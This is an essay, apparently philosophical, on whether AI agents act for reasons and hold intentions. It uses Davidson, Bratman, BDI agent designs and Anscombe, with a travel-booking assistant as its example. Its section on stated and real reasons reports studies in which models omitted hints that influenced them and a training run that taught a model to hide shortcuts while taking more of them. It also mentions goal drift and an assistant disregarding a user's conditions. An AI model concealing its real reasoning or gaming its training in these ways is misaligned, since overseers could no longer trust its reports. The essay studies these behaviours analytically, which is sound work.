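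Another proposal is to have brain scientists find out which physical processes normally lead from a desire to a movement. Keil objects that nature doesn't divide causal chains into normal and deviant ones. The side effects of a medicine differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them, and a chemist couldn't identify them without knowing what the medicine was for. A third proposal requires the agent to stay in control of the movement. Control does seem to be what the climber lacks, but the theory was supposed to explain control using only beliefs, desires and causes, so it can't take control for granted.

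John Bishop proposes asking whether the behaviour would have differed in a matching way if the intention had been different. The climber's behaviour fails this test, because the same attack of nerves would have loosened his hands even if he had meant to let out only a metre of rope. Keil thinks the test requires more than a theory like Davidson's can supply. It is still useful for studying machines, because researchers can change a system's internal state and run it again.

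### What Ana's assistant would need

Ana asked for a refundable ticket for under 80 euros, and her assistant bought a cheaper, non-refundable one. To have bought it for a reason, the assistant would need a state that works as a pro-attitude towards purchases that meet at least part of her request, and another that represents this purchase as one of them. The two states would together have to cause the purchase, and do so because of what they represent. Ana's message can't itself be the pro-attitude, because the assistant could represent what she wants accurately and be unaffected by it, just as I can know what my neighbour wants for dinner without doing anything about it.

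Several processes could have led to the same purchase. If the assistant misread the fare as refundable, it resembles the man on the plane to Ontario, because it bought a non-refundable ticket unintentionally. If it read the fare correctly but gave more weight to the price, it bought a cheap ticket for a reason, while representing the drawback. Training may instead have left it with a tendency to pick the lowest fare on any list. It might then represent everything Ana asked for without those representations affecting what it bought, like the driver who had a reason to signal but was waving.

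A mechanical version of the climber case is also possible. Suppose the assistant's search for a refundable ticket leads it to download so many pages of fare rules that they overflow its working text. The software around the model then follows a default rule and buys the first ticket on the list, which happens to be refundable and to cost 75 euros. The assistant's representation of the goal has caused a purchase that meets the goal, but the assistant didn't buy the ticket for that reason.

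Ana couldn't tell from the receipt which of these had happened. An experimenter could find out more by changing one thing at a time. The experimenter could edit the fare rules on the page, or alter the internal activity that seems to represent "refundable", and see whether the assistant chose a different ticket to match. In the overflow case, it would buy the first ticket on the list whichever goal it represented. Arghal and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on the model in their grid mazes, but the results left it unclear whether the model's map was guiding its moves. So Davidson's conditions can be tested in language models, but nobody has yet shown that the models meet them.

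### Searching ahead

The conditions are easier to check in a system whose designers built in a procedure for choosing. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems can act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search forward. Before acting, such a system predicts where each available action would lead and how good the result would be. In Butlin's view, it therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts.

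In the game where the choice is between a coin and a door with a prize behind it, DQN stores the number 9 for the door but not why the door is worth opening. A system that searches forward represents that the door leads to a room containing a prize worth 10. It compares this with the coin's value and opens the door. The value it gives the prize plays the role of Davidson's pro-attitude, and its prediction about the door plays the role of the belief. "In the right way" also has a fairly clear meaning here, because the designers wrote the step that compares the options. If a motor fault pushed the door open, the comparison would not have caused it to open.

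Searching forward can't be the only way to act for a reason, because people would then act for reasons much less often than we suppose. An experienced driver changes gear without comparing possible futures, yet she seems to do it for a reason, which is to stop the engine straining. When she borrows an automatic car and her hand still goes to where the gear lever would be, it is much harder to find a reason for that movement. Butlin's argument requires only the weaker claim that systems which search forward can act for reasons.

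Language-model agents can search forward in words. Before buying anything, Ana's assistant might write that the 49-euro ticket can't be returned, that Ana may have to cancel, and that it should look for another fare. If those sentences determine what the assistant does next, they play much the same role as the predictions of a system that searches forward.

### Whose reasons are they?

Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, the kind a rat has when it presses a lever to get pellets. Dung thinks acting for a reason takes more, because the reason must belong to the system as a whole. When you reach for a cup, your brain calculates how different arm movements would turn out. You can't experience those calculations or think them over, and they are not your reasons for reaching. If weighing possible outcomes were enough, they would count as reasons.

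Dung proposes two conditions that are together sufficient for acting for reasons. The first is that the system has beliefs, meaning states that carry structured information, combine flexibly with each other and with different motives, and change in response to new evidence. Some present or near-future systems that search forward might have such states. The second is that the system can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. Dung leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in some other way.

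If acting for reasons required the ability to reflect, rats and human infants would not act for reasons. The driver who changes gear out of habit still would, because she is able to reflect even when she isn't doing so. She could say why she changed down, and she could decide to drive differently. Davidson would have accepted excluding rats, since he argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that creatures without language don't have beliefs.

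Stephen Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* offers a way to avoid choosing between these views. Some actions are intelligent ways of achieving a purpose, and there are reasons why they occur, but the agent cares only about the outcome and may not be aware of having reasons. In other cases, the agent is aware of her reasons as reasons, and this awareness helps cause her to act. A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets once they have made it sick acts in the first way. Butlin's systems seem to do so too, if we accept that they have purposes. Dung is right that they don't ask themselves, as a person might, whether a low price is a good enough reason to ignore a friend's request, but that doesn't show that they act for no reason at all.

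### Patterns, sampling and choice

Anandi Hattiangadi raised an objection specific to language models in her talk at the IVADO symposium. According to Facal's report, she argued that these models are sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. People naturally interpret behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and a model that learned from human writing will behave in ways that invite this interpretation. Its resemblance to human behaviour does not show that the model has the capacities that make people agents. She also rejected the assumption that more intelligent systems will automatically become agents, and saw a more immediate danger in people treating models as agents and trusting them too much.

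This objection doesn't exclude animals from acting for reasons. A rat can't be copying a description of an animal that has gone off its food, because it has never read one. A language model was trained on countless accounts of people changing their plans, so when it changes its own, that is weaker evidence that it has a reason. However, we can't tell what states a model developed to reproduce patterns in text just from knowing that it learned them. Predicting what a traveller in a story will do next might require a model to keep track of what she wants and believes. Hattiangadi's argument is a good reason not to infer too much from behaviour, but it doesn't show that models lack beliefs and desires.

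In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) tries to show from how language models work that they do not act for reasons. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the replies unpredictable but does not amount to choice, because the system does not weigh alternatives or commit itself to one. He says the same of "reasoning" models that write out intermediate steps or generate several answers and keep the most frequent, because they don't recognise any of the alternatives as a competing reason. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and, in another conversation, justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

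Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but if a model has reasons, we should look for them before the draw. Suppose that Ana's assistant gives the refundable ticket a probability of 0.2 when she hasn't mentioned refunds, and 0.95 when she has. Her request changes the probability before the draw. Developers can also switch off the randomness, so that the software always takes the most probable word, without changing any earlier step. And if random variation ruled out acting for reasons, then animals couldn't act for reasons either. Psychologists commonly model the choices of rats and people with the same formula, called softmax, that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities.

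Keshet's description of training is also out of date for many current agents. He writes that models train by predicting the next word of existing text and that sampling happens only after training. In reinforcement learning, a model samples its own attempts during training, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The model's behaviour therefore no longer comes only from statistical regularities in human writing, though this doesn't prove that it responds to reasons.

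The stronger part of Keshet's argument is about ownership. He thinks an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and answer for them. He also thinks its thoughts must mean something to it, whereas a thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it. The habitual driver meets these requirements, but rats and infants presumably don't. Keshet could accept that result, since his subject is moral responsibility and we don't blame rats. But his requirements are then too strong as a general test of acting for reasons.

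### Aims and side effects

An agent usually foresees more outcomes than it aims for. Ana's assistant may predict that buying a ticket will lead the train company to send her advertisements, but that doesn't make them part of its reason for buying. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an online introduction to modelling agents with causal diagrams, holds that goal-directed agents "do things for reasons". Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop this approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which formally defines the outcomes an agent intends.

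The basic idea is to imagine that an outcome was guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then have been at least as good, the agent was acting to bring about that outcome. In simplified form, an agent that chooses policy π intends an outcome Y if, for some alternative policy π′,

E[U | π′, with Y guaranteed] ≥ E[U | π]

where U is the agent's utility, the number that represents how good the result is for it, and E is the average. Guaranteeing Y means fixing it as it would have turned out under π. If the agent needs several outcomes together, Y is the smallest set of outcomes that makes the formula true, so that irrelevant ones don't get in.

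Suppose the assistant's utility goes up by 10 if Ana has a ticket and down by 1 if she gets advertisements. Buying brings both, for a utility of 9, and not buying brings 0. If Ana were certain to have a ticket anyway, not buying would score 10, which is better than 9, so the assistant intends her to have a ticket. If she were certain to get the advertisements anyway, not buying would score −1, which is worse than 9, so the advertisements are only a side effect. Under the definition, means are intended too. If the payment were guaranteed to go through, and a ticket always followed a payment, the assistant would not need to buy anything, so it also intends the payment.

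The definition suggests a test that uses only the system's behaviour. An experimenter tells the assistant that Ana's employer has already bought her a ticket, and sees whether the assistant still buys one. Ward and colleagues used their definition to infer from behaviour what reinforcement learning agents and language models intended. But a thermostat would also meet the definition if we assigned it a utility for a warm room. So the definition is most useful for identifying which outcomes a system acts for, once we have other grounds for thinking it acts for reasons.

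Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, also separate purpose from foresight. They propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five features of their behaviour, including these two, so that people can decide how much oversight a system needs. They have not yet tested the scoring on real systems. Their overall score is the average of the five, which hides the distinction between purpose and foresight, because swapping a system's scores for the two would leave the average unchanged.

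### Stated reasons and real ones

Language models, unlike rats, can explain their behaviour in words. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of whether models mention the considerations that influence them. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, or in a message stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

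In their written reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not just being brief. Both models are now old, and leaving out a hint is not the same as giving a false reason, but a reader of the reasoning would often have been misled about why the model chose its answer.

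Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to write less about its shortcuts without reducing how often it took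 them.

People are unreliable about their reasons too. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph she had rejected, and asked her why she had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call the effect *choice blindness* and the sincere invention of such explanations *confabulation*.

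People who confabulate can still act for reasons. If a reason is a cause, as Davidson held, a person can be wrong about which reason she acted on, just as she can be wrong about other causes. The same goes for models. A professor's opinion is quite a good reason to choose an answer, and a model that relies on it without mentioning it may still be acting for that reason. The omissions are a bigger problem for Dung's kind of reflection, because a model that reviews only the reasons it has written down may never consider the one it acted on.

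The people in the experiment also explained their choices afterwards, when the explanation could no longer affect the choice, whereas a model writes its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Another study in the review found that three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training, meaning that their written reasoning was a better guide to what influenced their answers. That study tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. A similar test for Ana's assistant would be to insert the sentence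 "a non-refundable ticket is no use to Ana" into its reasoning just before it pays, and see whether it still buys the ticket.

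## Can an AI system form an intention and keep to it?

Davidson's theory explains an action by the desire and belief that caused it. But people often decide what to do long before they do it. If Ana decides on Monday to visit a client in Lyon on Friday, she has that intention from Monday on, even before she has done anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts and from acting intentionally. Intention for the future matters especially for AI systems that work on one task for hours, since they have to carry a decision from one step to the next.

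### What an intention adds to a desire and a belief

Some philosophers have tried to reduce intentions for the future to combinations of desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that this is a mistake, because people are planners who often settle in advance what they will do.

Desires and intentions are subject to different standards of rationality. Ana can rationally want to be in Lyon on Friday and also want to spend Friday at home, but it would be irrational for her to intend to do both if she knew that she couldn't. A person can also want to do something and expect to do it without intending to. A man on a diet may want a dessert tonight and expect to give in, while still intending to refuse it.

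According to Bratman's planning theory, an intention is a commitment that we can understand through its effects. Once Ana intends to go to Lyon on Friday, she normally treats the question of whether to go as settled, and she sets off when the day comes. She also has to work out how to get there, and she won't seriously consider options that conflict with the trip, such as lunch in Paris that day.

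Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan leaves open how he will get from his hotel to the airport. He doesn't consider the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He can still take a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. He makes this choice based on his desires and beliefs, but his earlier plans determine which options he compares.

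Three norms apply to intentions that do these jobs. *Consistency* requires that a person's plans fit with each other and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. *Means-end coherence* requires her to decide on the necessary steps in time to take them. Ana can leave the choice of train open on Monday, but she can't rationally keep intending to go on Friday if she knows she has to book by Thursday and doesn't intend to. *Stability* requires her not to reopen settled questions too easily.

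These norms would matter much less to an agent that could instantly work out the best thing to do. Such an agent could make each decision when it came up. People need time to deliberate, and can't do much else meanwhile. They also need to coordinate, both with other people and with their own later actions. Ana's client can arrange to meet her only if Ana's plans are fairly reliable.

Because intentions are stable, it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would reasonably have abandoned after reconsidering it. Suppose Bratman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might prefer the concert if he thought it all through again. But thinking it through takes time and may upset other plans, and these drawbacks could outweigh what he would gain by switching. Davidson had compared an intention for the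 future to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now believes. Bratman thinks this comparison neglects the reasons for sticking to a plan when those beliefs change a little.

Bratman doesn't want people to deliberate each time about whether to deliberate, because they would get stuck. They mostly rely on habits of noticing when something has gone wrong. He judges these habits by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run, and he thinks it is reasonable not to reconsider an intention when this results from a reasonable habit.

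### The 1988 architecture

Bratman worked with two computer scientists, Israel and Pollack, to turn this theory into a design for artificial agents. Their paper *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) responded to a gap between two lines of research. AI planning programs worked out the steps to a goal, but usually relied on the world not changing in the meantime. Decision theory compared options, but took the list of options as given. A real agent has to work out steps and compare options while the world changes around it.

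Their design has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a library of recipes, which are plans that the agent knows about but has not necessarily adopted. Suppose an agent has decided to read a certain book today. The design then works as follows:

1. A *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to complete the plan. It might propose borrowing the book from a library or buying it.
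2. An *opportunity analyser* watches for changes in the world and proposes options that nobody was looking for, such as a chance to hear the book's author speak.
3. A *compatibility filter* checks each option against existing plans. If the agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, the filter removes the option of buying the book with cash.
4. A *filter override* runs alongside the filter. It can rescue an incompatible option that meets certain conditions, and the earlier intention then comes up for reconsideration.
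5. *Deliberation* compares the options that are left and adds the chosen one to the agent's plans as a new intention.

The filter saves effort only if checking an option takes less work than deliberating about it. Bratman and colleagues therefore accept a filter that makes some mistakes.

The override, which prompts an agent to reconsider its plan, is the hardest part to design. "Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube. When Rosie arrives, it finds that the contrast has been turned down. It reconsiders and turns the contrast up, saving an expensive tube. In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie compares repair with replacement at length and finds that repair is slightly better, but the comparison takes more effort than the improvement justifies. In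 a third version, Rosie finds a slightly different spare tube and ignores it. The spare is a little better, but ignoring it is the right policy because looking into it would keep Rosie from more important work.

No setting of the override gets every such case right. A more sensitive override will make Rosie waste more time on comparisons, while a less sensitive one will make Rosie miss more cheap repairs. Later simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff showed that the best setting depends on the environment. Agents that always finished a task before reconsidering did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did better when it changed very fast.

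### Commitment as a formula

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to state exactly when an agent may give up a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. Shortening the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, we can say that agent x has a persistent goal that φ if and only if it meets three conditions:

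1. Cₓ(later φ): x has chosen for φ to become true later.
2. Bₓ(¬φ): x believes that φ is not true yet.
3. Bₓ(φ) ∨ Bₓ(□¬φ) comes before ¬Cₓ(later φ): before x stops choosing φ, x must come to believe either that φ is true or that it never will be.

Here φ is a state of affairs, such as Ana having a ticket. C stands for choosing and B for believing. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". The third condition is the commitment.

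On this account, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing it immediately after believing it is about to do so. The belief requirement is meant to exclude accidents, such as that of Davidson's climber, whose hands loosened from nerves without his first believing he was about to let go.

Munindar Singh pointed out that the formula also has some odd results. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is not yet achieved, so an agent that has just rung an alarm cannot intend to have rung it, and its second ring in a row can't be intentional. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. The first ring warns the people within earshot at that moment, and the second warns those within earshot a second later. Singh also showed that an agent's intention could be guaranteed to come true even if the agent did nothing to fulfil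 it. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

A more practical worry is that the definition makes agents too stubborn. If Ana's client cancels the meeting, an assistant with a persistent goal of getting her a ticket to Lyon would have to keep trying, because she still doesn't have one and getting one is still possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also let an agent hold a goal relative to a condition, such as Ana wanting to travel, and drop the goal when that condition no longer holds.

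Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff let the designer choose how firmly an agent keeps its intentions. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) treats intentions as a basic attitude alongside beliefs and desires (BDI stands for belief, desire, intention) and distinguishes several kinds of commitment. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent gives up if it no longer has the goal, so it would stop looking for Ana's ticket when she no longer wanted to go.

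Rao and Georgeff (1995) argued that a system working in real time needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Their programs run in a loop. On each cycle, the program lists the options that recent events suggest, selects some, adds them to its intentions and carries out a step. It then checks for new events and drops any intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. The paper also describes OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. The wind may change while such a program is still working out the order of landings. If it started again after every change, it might never finish, but if it ignored all changes, it would soon be following a bad plan.

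### When the train sells out

Suppose Ana has to be in Lyon by noon, and her AI assistant has decided to book the 9:10 train. The train sells out before the assistant can pay. Once the assistant believes it can't book that train, rational consistency requires it to drop the intention to do so.

The assistant keeps its larger intention, to get Ana a refundable ticket for under 80 euros. The plan is now missing a step, so the assistant looks for other trains and finds three. The 8:10 costs 76 euros and is refundable. The 9:40 costs 62 euros but isn't refundable. The 10:40 is refundable and costs 58 euros, but arrives after noon. The filter removes the last two because they conflict with the rest of the plan, and the assistant books the 8:10.

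If the 8:10 had cost 95 euros, no train would have met all of Ana's conditions, and the assistant would have had to give up the larger intention too. A well-designed assistant would then go back to Ana. It would be a mistake to drop whichever condition was easiest to give up and carry on without telling her.

Now suppose the 9:10 hasn't sold out, but a refundable seat on the 8:40 appears for 66 euros. The assistant can still do what it planned, so it isn't obliged to reconsider. Switching would save 4 euros, but the assistant would first have to check that Ana can reach the station in time and that her client can meet the earlier train. If checking is more trouble than 4 euros is worth, the assistant should book the 9:10, even though it would pick the 8:40 if it compared the trains afresh and considered nothing else.

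The assistant doesn't know in advance whether a comparison will be worth making, and working that out could take as long as the comparison. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, looks for a rule for when to reconsider that takes little computation and works for any task. Earlier rules tended to fail one of these two requirements. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested agents in Tileworld, a grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Their agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth more points than the one it was heading for, by a large enough margin. That check takes little computation, but it fails if the agent needs only three more points and needs them quickly, since a nearby three-point hole is then better than a distant one worth ten. Comparing the overall desirability of the two holes would fix this, but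 the agent would already be deliberating if it did that.

Cariani's rule is to reconsider when an alternative is much better in some single respect that the agent can check at almost no cost:

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is how well an option does in respect i, such as price or speed, and τᵢ is the threshold for that respect. The rule compares the alternative only with the agent's current answer to the same question, so it never compares a hotel with a train.

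If the assistant's price threshold is 15 euros, it will ignore the seat on the 8:40, which is only 4 euros cheaper. A coach for 25 euros is 45 euros cheaper than the 9:10, so the assistant will reconsider. It may then find that the coach takes five hours, and keep to its plan. Cariani expects such false alarms, because a rule that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

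The rule can also miss good options. If the threshold for speed is 30 minutes, a train that is 14 euros cheaper and 29 minutes faster won't trigger reconsideration, though almost anyone would prefer it. A designer could add a combined measure of price and speed, but each addition makes the check more like the deliberation it was meant to avoid.

Some philosophers still think that intentions consist of beliefs and desires. As Cariani points out, an engineer needn't settle this. An agent's plans can have their own function in its design, whatever they consist of.

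### Does planning come before intention?

A newer objection, in *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), comes from reinforcement learning. It disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that the agent then switches from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper defines planning as what a model-based system does when it simulates where its actions would lead. On that definition, planning is a way of deliberating, so an intention can't come before it, and the agent evaluates means and ends together.

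For example, suppose a successful meeting in Lyon is worth 10 to Ana and a video call is worth 6. If she has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time and a late arrival is worth nothing, the trip is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and she should go. If the trains become less reliable and her chance falls to 50 per cent, the trip is worth 5, and she should call instead. So she can't sensibly choose the end before thinking about the trains. In multi-stage experiments, people's choices respond to such probabilities as well as to the rewards at the end.

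A defender of Bratman can accept all of this about how Ana makes her decision, because Bratman never required people to choose ends without considering means. On his view, once Ana has decided to go, she treats the trip as settled and works out the details, without running the whole simulation again each time she sees a timetable. She still deliberates, but about a narrower question, as Bratman does when he chooses between the cab and the bus. Bratman counts this later filling in of details as part of planning, but the paper's definition leaves it out.

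There is also evidence that choosing a goal changes how people treat their options. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), review experiments in which people stay with a chosen goal more than they would if they were only maximising reward. In one, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned this after choosing tended to keep their goal, though they had not yet put anything into it. In another study, people increasingly ignored information about alternatives as they pursued a goal, but still noticed when their own goal lost value. People can also stay committed to a goal while changing how they pursue it. Someone who has decided on lasagne and finds that the shop has no pasta sheets may drive to another shop rather than cook something else.

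Holton and colleagues suggest that this saves mental effort and protects people from passing temptations. A supporter of reinforcement learning could reply that an agent that included effort in its calculations would stick to its goals too. That may be true, but such an agent would then store a decision, stop comparing alternatives and reopen the question only under certain conditions. It would have something that functions as an intention, whatever we call it. The challenge is a stronger objection to the idea that deciding and planning always come in a fixed order than to the idea that agents need commitments.

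### Do language models commit themselves?

A program like Rao and Georgeff's keeps the agent's intentions in a particular data store, where anyone can look them up. A language-model agent may write "Plan: book the 9:10" in its working text, but that sentence alone isn't an intention. It is like a shopping list, which matters because somebody means to buy what is on it. The question is whether anything in the agent, perhaps including the written plan, settles what it will do and guides its later steps.

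Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have intentions in Bratman's sense, which commit an agent to an outcome. They argue that developers optimise chatbots to produce text that scores well on a *reward model*, which predicts what human raters would prefer. An agent that commits itself limits its later deliberation and may miss the best option. A system that aims for the highest-scoring text at each point has no obvious need to limit itself this way. Because the reward model scores texts, it also doesn't consistently favour conveying any particular message. Stone and Stojnić therefore find it unclear that chatbots commit themselves to any specific outcome, though they think the text chatbots produce is still meaningful.

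Like Hattiangadi's objection, this argument relies on a rather quick inference from how developers train a chatbot to how it works. Training that rewards good results may produce a system that makes commitments, if commitments help it get those results. Similarly, a poet who wants to please an audience may do better by choosing a rhyme early. Whether a model makes such commitments is a question about its internal processes, which researchers have investigated.

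In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added activity representing "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

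Changing the internal state changed the rest of the line to match, which is good evidence that the model was aiming at a word several steps ahead. Like an intention, the state influenced both where the line would end and the words leading there. However, activity for "habit" was also present at the end of the first line, so the model may have been holding several candidates open rather than settling on one. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would resist reconsidering. The plan lasted for only one line of verse, much less time than a commitment that lasts through a day's work.

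Tests over longer tasks are more relevant to stability. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading task, then pressured them towards other goals. All the models drifted from their assigned goal to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text. This differs from reconsidering too readily, because an agent that copies its recent behaviour can lose its goal without comparing it with anything else or deciding to give it up.

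An agent should also recognise when its goal has become impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution, and checked every step with software. The models either wrote out a complete plan or acted one step at a time. When acting, they could inspect the situation between steps, but any action the rules didn't allow ended the attempt. The best set-up solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, but none solved more than 40 per cent by acting step by step.

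Acting should have been no harder than planning, because an agent could always have requested the task description, written the same plan and followed it. But the agents changed things far more often than they checked them, and most of their failures came from attempting impossible actions. They also recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the unsolvable tasks. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old, so the exact figures may not hold for today's best agents.

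The last result may reflect the agents' beliefs more than any excessive commitment. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may keep a goal until it *believes* that the goal is impossible, and these agents mostly failed to work out that theirs was.

Some engineers respond to such problems by giving language models the stores that the older programs had. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, argue that language models tend to forget commitments because they must work out afresh what they are doing from their working text. They also calculate that a model which gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a 30-step task only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). This assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. In their system, software outside the model records the current intention and a condition for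 counting it as achieved. The model writes a plan and carries out the steps, and a separate check decides whether each step has succeeded. If a step fails, the model has to plan again.

Early results are weak. With a small model, the system answered 9.4 per cent of 53 test questions, both with and without a library of plans from earlier runs. Lawton and colleagues attribute much of this to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools. Still, the design shows that an agent's intention needn't be inside the language model. If the stored record controls what the model works on next, and the software keeps it until there is a reason to remove it, then the record plays much of the role Bratman gives to an intention, for the system as a whole.

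The experiments on human goals suggest a test for agents that have no such record. An experimenter could offer Ana's assistant two trains that it chooses about equally often, let it choose one, then make the other slightly cheaper and compare its choice with that of a fresh copy that sees the new prices from the start. If the assistant has formed an intention, it should stay with its first choice more often than the fresh copy picks that train. It might do so only because it is repeating a name already in its working text, so the experimenter should then announce that the train has sold out. An assistant that was only repeating itself might keep trying to book that train, while one with an intention should give it up and keep looking for another way to get Ana to Lyon by noon.

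## Do AI systems know what they are doing?

A woman on her way out the door can usually tell you at once where she is going and why. On Davidson's theory, her action is intentional because the right attitudes caused it, whether or not she can report them. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) makes her answer much more central to intentional action. Anscombe thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. If she was right, an AI system could choose sensibly and keep to a plan and still not act intentionally, because it lacked this kind of knowledge.

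### The question "Why?"

McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* discusses Anscombe's proposal that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' has application". In this sense, the question asks for a reason for acting. If you knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled you, you can say why it happened, but the noise wasn't your reason for doing it. The question also doesn't apply if the movement was involuntary, or if you can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". It does apply if you answer "For no particular reason", so someone can doodle intentionally without having a particular reason to.

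If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, you can answer "Why?" about turning on the light but not about alerting the burglar.

*The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) treats Anscombe's best-known example as the centrepiece of her book. In the example, a man is moving his arm up and down. By doing so, he is working a pump and filling the water tank of a house. Because he knows the water is poisoned, he is also poisoning the people who live there, who belong to a government he wants to bring down. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says he is supplying the house, and so on. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action.

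The man has to see each step as a way of taking the next one. It would make no sense for him to say he was going upstairs to get his camera if he knew it was in the cellar. He hopes a golden age will follow the fall of the government, but he has no idea how his pumping would lead to one, so bringing it about isn't part of what he is doing. He also can't choose whichever description of his action suits him. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows about the poison but tells himself he intends only to earn his wages. She thinks it would be absurd if telling himself this could settle what he was doing.

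### Knowing without looking

A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting that she will fail because she hasn't revised, or announcing that she will fail on purpose by handing in a blank paper as a protest. The prediction needs to be supported by evidence that she will fail, but the announcement needs a reason for failing. Anscombe's claim about knowledge depends on this difference. The protester knows what she is going to do because she has decided to do it, so she doesn't have to study her own behaviour.

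Anscombe also compares two lists. A man takes a shopping list round a shop, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical, but Thompson (1998) explains in the encyclopedia article *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that they differ in what has to change when list and basket don't match. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper puts the margarine back.

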